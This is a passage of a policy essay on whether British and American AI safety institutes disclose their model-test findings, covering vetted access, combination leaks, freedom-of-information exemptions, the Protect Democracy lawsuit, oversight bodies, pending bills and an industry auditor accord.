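Google's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) recommends the technique for highly sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing where the model, data or questions must stay confidential, for reasons that may include national security (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

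An enclave doesn't make results public by itself, however. The paper on the Gemini trials contains no scores. The public gains nothing if the institute and the developer agree to send the total score only to each other. But if they agreed before the run to send it straight to a public website, neither could suppress it after seeing the result.

### Letting vetted outsiders in

Some checks require access to the questions and answers. Statistical agencies already give researchers this kind of access to personal records. A researcher applies with a specific project, passes a background check and works in a secure room, and staff inspect the findings before they leave the room. For Model A, a visiting virologist might find that 20 of the 150 questions were ambiguous and publish a corrected score without revealing any of the questions.

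Giving outside researchers access to restricted results takes staff time and secure space, and each extra reader is another person who could leak. The more serious problem is that an institute that chooses its own reviewers can choose friendly ones. It would help to publish the entry criteria, let rejected applicants appeal, and allow staff to remove hazardous details, but not criticism, from researchers' findings.

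The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies a version of this idea to the classified American process. Its October proposal starts from the NSA director's power both to set the threshold for a "covered" model and to decide which models meet it. Nobody outside can catch a mistake, so the federation wants the Defense Department to appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

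The federation concedes that another layer of review would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. It also argues that they would be impartial because they don't depend on AI developers for funding. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so an assessor might be willing to contradict Anthropic but reluctant to contradict the NSA. The public would also learn very little from an assessment unless the assessor could publish at least its conclusion.

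The federation's other proposal, which requires no security clearance, is that NIST consult the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA and then publish the criteria for the "trusted partners" that get new models early. A hospital or power company could use a list of required functions and safeguards to see whether it qualifies, and the list would reveal nothing about any model's abilities.

### When harmless releases add up

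All these methods share a weakness, because reviewers usually judge one document at a time while an attacker can combine several. Suppose the institute has published Model A's total of 93 correct answers out of 150. A year later, in a paper on testing methods, it mentions that Model A got 66 out of 120 when questions on one sensitive type of laboratory work were left out. Each figure looks harmless alone, but subtracting one from the other shows that Model A answered 27 of the 30 sensitive questions correctly, or 90%, which is the kind of detail the institute had reserved for vetted researchers. Outsiders used a similar subtraction on the NSA's cryptography warning of December 2026.

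Rounding helps a little. If the institute had reported both scores to the nearest 5%, as 60% and 55%, the hidden score could have been anything from about 60% to 100%. But scientists would lose precision they need to compare models. A better safeguard is a register of everything the institute has released about each model, which staff check before every new publication. The register would also have to include what the institute knows of other people's documents, since the missing number might come from the developer's system card or another government's report. Staff still couldn't check against documents that don't exist yet.

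The argument for withholding a fact because it could be combined with others is much more persuasive when somebody can describe a plausible combination and the harm it would do, as with the 27 correct answers. In that case the institute could leave the second score out of its methods paper and still publish the total. Some officials would go further and publish nothing, because any fact might be harmful in combination with others, but that reasoning has no natural limit and would also rule out publishing the model's name.

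## Who can make governments disclose their findings?

As far as the public record shows, no outsider has forced either institute to publish a test result. Redaction logs and reporting templates only work if officials want to use them. When officials don't, requesters can go to court under freedom-of-information law, legislators can demand papers, and auditors can inspect files. But all of them have little access to the most secret tests.

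### What the law lets officials withhold

Anyone can ask a British or American public body for a document it holds, and the body has to hand it over unless an exemption applies. Both institutes are covered because they belong to government departments. The exemptions that matter most for AI tests are:

| What officials want to protect | US exemption | Must they weigh the public interest? | UK exemption | Must they weigh the public interest? |
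|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Exemption 1, for classified material | No | Section 24 | Yes |
| The work of security agencies | Exemption 3, through a 1959 law on the NSA | No | Section 23 | No |
| Information a company supplied in confidence | Exemption 4 | No | Section 41 | Partly, within the law of confidence |
| Trade secrets and commercial interests | Exemption 4 | No | Section 43 | Yes |
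| Internal advice and drafts | Exemption 5 | No | Sections 35 and 36 | Usually |

Where British officials must weigh the public interest, they have to release the document unless the case for secrecy outweighs the case for openness. American law has no such test for classified or commercial material. Since 2016, American agencies have generally had to foresee some harm from disclosure before withholding a document, but they don't have to consider how the public would benefit from its release.

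In both countries, disclosure depends heavily on who ran the test. UK AISI isn't on the legal list of security bodies, even though it calls itself a security institute. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is on the list, and the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ. If the centre supplied part of a UK AISI test, officials can refuse to release that part without considering the public interest. Similarly, in the US, the 1959 law lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its activities. The June 2026 order gave the NSA a leading role in judging models' cyber abilities, which made the results harder to obtain than CAISI's unclassified ones.

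Developer confidentiality is a weak defence for withholding findings that a government produced itself. Suppose a British hospital asks for UK AISI's unpublished finding that a hypothetical Model A broke into 6 of 20 simulated networks. Section 41 covers only information that a public body obtained from someone else, and the institute produced this score itself. Unless the score revealed something the developer had supplied, such as the design of a filter, officials would have to argue that disclosure would damage national security or commercial interests, and then weigh the public interest. The hospital would have a decent case if Model A were already on sale, but a poor one before then. In the US, Exemption 4 has a similar limit, since it protects commercial information "obtained from a person" outside the government.

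That is an inference from the law. No British ruling on a request for UK AISI's unpublished results is publicly known, so it isn't clear how the Information Commissioner, who hears complaints about refusals, would strike the balance. The institute could also rely on an exemption for research it still intends to publish. Officials in both countries can sometimes refuse to say whether a document exists, which would keep even the fact of a test secret.

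A request for only the number of models the institute tested in 2026 might have a better chance. British departments can refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of staff time, but counting the models shouldn't take that long. The public could then work out what share of its tests the institute publishes.

Even requesters who are entitled to a document may not receive it until the developer has replaced the model it describes. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Americans made a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, the backlog reached a new high, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request.

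### The Protect Democracy case

The most important attempt so far to force disclosure concerns the rules of the American review, not its results. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) to two White House offices (the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the text of the framework for reviewing models before release, the names of the participating companies, and the framework's legal authority. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse in which AI companies help to find and fix software flaws.

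The request didn't ask for test results and didn't go to NIST, so even a complete victory would not produce a single CAISI report.

Protect Democracy's argument was about favouritism as much as safety. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump took a close personal interest in how much companies gave to his political causes. If officials use secret criteria to decide which customers get a model first, outsiders can't tell whether a donor got better treatment. The group offered no evidence that donors had received better treatment, but publishing the criteria would make it much easier to check.

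The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that limited resources meant it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to expedite its request and sued in the federal court in Washington on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asks the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

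They gave several reasons for the rush. A law that GOLD EAGLE relied on was due to expire at the end of September. California's legislature was voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and companies were investing under rules they couldn't read. New models were also going through the review, each under "undisclosed rules that can never be publicly examined in time to matter".

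The first result was the 132 heavily redacted pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. When Marcus reported on them on 15 September, Protect Democracy's counsel expected to agree a timetable for further documents very soon. Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint report that the two sides filed with the court that day. It still wanted the framework's text and the legal authority, but it now asked for the documents identifying the "trusted partners" that get models early instead of a general list of participating companies. For GOLD EAGLE, it asked for the terms the government had given AI companies.

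On 30 October the cyber director's office refused to release anything, in a letter that also covered the other three agencies. The Information reported the refusal on 2 November and contrasted it with the September agreement. The refusal didn't necessarily break that agreement, because such agreements normally settle what officials will look for and when they will answer, and officials can still claim exemptions afterwards.

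The letter came with an index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account by a small news site, lists 30 records:

| Records withheld in full | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another law), 5 (internal advice) |
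| Draft of the executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (commercial confidentiality) |

The first line contradicts the White House official who called the framework unclassified in August. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified material. The official may have been wrong, or somebody may have classified the text later. American rules have long allowed classification even after a request arrives, if a senior official takes responsibility. Protect Democracy had argued that the June order made only the benchmarking method classified. The government now says the framework is classified too, and until a judge rules on that claim, it would be a mistake to assume the text is either unclassified or properly classified.

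The claim under Exemption 3 looks weaker. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. The Act seems unlikely to cover a framework the government wrote itself, though the framework might quote or describe something a company supplied. Commercial confidentiality is a better reason to withhold the emails, because the government says it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists.

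It is also hard to believe that officials couldn't release any part of seven pages about a voluntary programme. The law requires them to separate what they can release from what they can't, and they said nothing could be separated. The framework presumably covers whom a company should contact and how long a review may last, and the maximum length is already in the June order.

The refusal still revealed that the emails told AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The latest email is dated 17 September, about seven weeks after the framework was finished. This is better evidence that the government was using its new powers over early access than anything it had announced, but it doesn't show which models the government reviewed or what the reviews found.

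No ruling on the exemptions had been reported by early December. The judge can read the documents in private and order all or part of them released, but American courts usually defer to officials on whether disclosure would harm national security. An official public statement can sometimes defeat an exemption, though an anonymous remark to a reporter probably doesn't count as official. Protect Democracy's best hope may be an order to release part of the framework, since the legal advice and the customer names have stronger protection.

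### What legislators and auditors can see

Many oversight bodies can read a document in private, so they don't need to persuade a court that the public should see it. But they cover the two institutes unevenly.

| Body | Does it cover the institute? | Can it see secret material? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Science and Senate Commerce committees | Yes, CAISI through NIST | Yes, in closed session | The majority controls subpoenas |
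| Commerce Department inspector general | Yes, CAISI | Yes | No authority over White House offices |
| US Government Accountability Office | Yes, CAISI | Often | The White House can resist |
| Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Yes, UK AISI | Not routinely | Needs a vote of the Commons to force ministers |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Not named in its published remit | Yes | The prime minister can keep passages out of its reports |
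| UK National Audit Office | Yes, through UK AISI's department | Yes, for its audits | May not question the merits of policy |

In 2026, American legislators mostly relied on letters to seek disclosure. Budd and Khanna could ask why CAISI had stopped publishing, but neither could compel an answer alone. That may change in January, when Democrats take over the majority, as Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. A committee they control could summon officials and demand the text of the June instruction to CAISI.

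A committee could also seek the findings from the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and any developer whose models CAISI tested presumably has some record of what CAISI found. A company would usually have weaker legal grounds than the White House for refusing a subpoena. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts more congressional oversight in the coming year and recommends that AI companies review their dealings with the government and check how they keep documents.

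If the NSA classified a result, members of Congress could read it in a closed session but couldn't freely repeat it. The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA, while the science and commerce committees oversee NIST, so no single committee sees the whole review by default.

The Commerce Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with a right to the department's records, could investigate who told CAISI to stop publishing and whether the stated reason was the real one, then publish a report with any hazardous detail removed. But Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, which gives the others some reason for caution. The White House has no inspector general, so if three senior CAISI officials move there, as is reportedly planned, the Commerce inspector general could not investigate their later decisions. The Government Accountability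 Office, which audits for Congress and publishes most of its reports, might try to do so. But it has struggled to get White House records before, and in 2002 a judge dismissed its lawsuit over Vice President Cheney's energy task force.

In Britain, the committee that oversees UK AISI doesn't routinely see secrets. The Intelligence and Security Committee does, but its published remit covers MI5, MI6, GCHQ and a handful of other named offices, and doesn't formally include UK AISI. The committee could ask GCHQ about its work with UK AISI, but that would leave out most of the testing. Adding UK AISI to the remit would be a simple fix. It would be particularly useful for the biology results, because members could check whether officials had withheld a result for the reason they gave, without publishing it.

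Ordinary select committees can "send for persons, papers and records", but if a minister refuses, the committee needs the whole House of Commons to back it. In December 2018 the Commons found ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on Brexit, and the government published the advice the next day. Members are unlikely to do the same over AI test scores, particularly if the governing party has a majority.

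The National Audit Office is probably the most promising British body for getting basic facts disclosed. It has a legal right to the documents it needs for its audits and normally publishes its findings. Without revealing dangerous details, it could report how many models the institute had tested, what the tests cost and how often the findings led to a fix, though it couldn't say that ministers were wrong to narrow the institute's remit.

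### What the proposed laws would publish

A new law could require governments to publish their findings, which would be more reliable than requesting documents one at a time. But the main proposals deal much more with testing or stopping models than with publishing what the government finds.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 | What it would change | Would the government have to publish results? |
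|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Before Congress | Writes CAISI's role into law | A legal role alone wouldn't require it |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced in September 2025 | Makes federal testing compulsory | No general duty |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026 | Lets the government block a model by proving an imminent catastrophe in court | Not through that power |
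| UK frontier AI legislation | Promised, but no bill | Unknown | Unknown |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | International principles on human control of AI | Undecided |

The AI Security and Innovation Act might help indirectly, by giving CAISI some protection from political pressure. But if Congress wants CAISI to publish its findings, it should say so, preferably with a deadline and a short list of permitted reasons for withholding them. Otherwise, a permanent CAISI could test every model without publishing any findings.

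The bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is the clearest example of a proposal to compel access to AI systems without making the test results public. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part. The programme would offer classified testing, give each developer a formal report on its own system and send Congress recommendations for permanent oversight. This would give legislators more information than they have now but very little to buyers, such as a hospital choosing between two models.

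Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would take a lighter approach, with no licences for evaluators. Its effect on openness may depend more on a clause that would override some state laws. Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. If the new version displaced California's law on safety documents, the public could lose an existing disclosure duty, depending on what the federal law put in its place.

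None of the American bills is likely to pass soon. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced, and Trump still opposes federal AI legislation.

Britain has even less legislation. Labour promised in 2024 to place binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not produced a bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had since indicated that international principles should come first. If ministers eventually write UK AISI into law, they will need to consider whether the Freedom of Information Act should cover it. Parliament exempted the research funder ARIA from the act when it created that body in 2022, and doing the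 same for UK AISI would close the route described above.

The international principles Burnham has in mind are the Manchester Compact, which Britain will seek during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that the compact should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. "Disclosure" could mean telling the public or telling other governments in confidence. UK AISI's account of its own July incident would be a good model for public disclosure. But G20 agreements generally aren't binding, and the US would have to accept a text that its current practice doesn't match.

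### Will the accord's auditors report to the public?

Outside auditors probably can't publish their findings unless the companies let them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire such auditors under the accord they reached with Trump on 29 September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines the White House announced in December. By the end of that month, each company should have an internal safety team, an auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The deadlines don't include publishing an audit, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish.

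The accord is about reporting within the company. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the board committee is meant to review internal progress reports on the company's controls, and that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as "a start", so the signatories may add to it later.

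Companies also have a legal reason to be careful about promising to publish. WilmerHale advises them to think hard before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. That is sensible advice for a company, but it may encourage vague promises, such as a commitment only to "hire an auditor", which a company can keep without showing anyone the result.

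Even a public audit wouldn't replace a government's findings. The auditors will work for the companies and examine the companies' controls, whereas CAISI and UK AISI can draw on what their governments know about attackers. The auditors might at least report that a government had tested a model and whether the company fixed the problems the government found. Anthropic and OpenAI already let other outside assessors publish under separate agreements that limit what they can reveal, and the companies could offer the accord's auditors the same terms before any of them start work.
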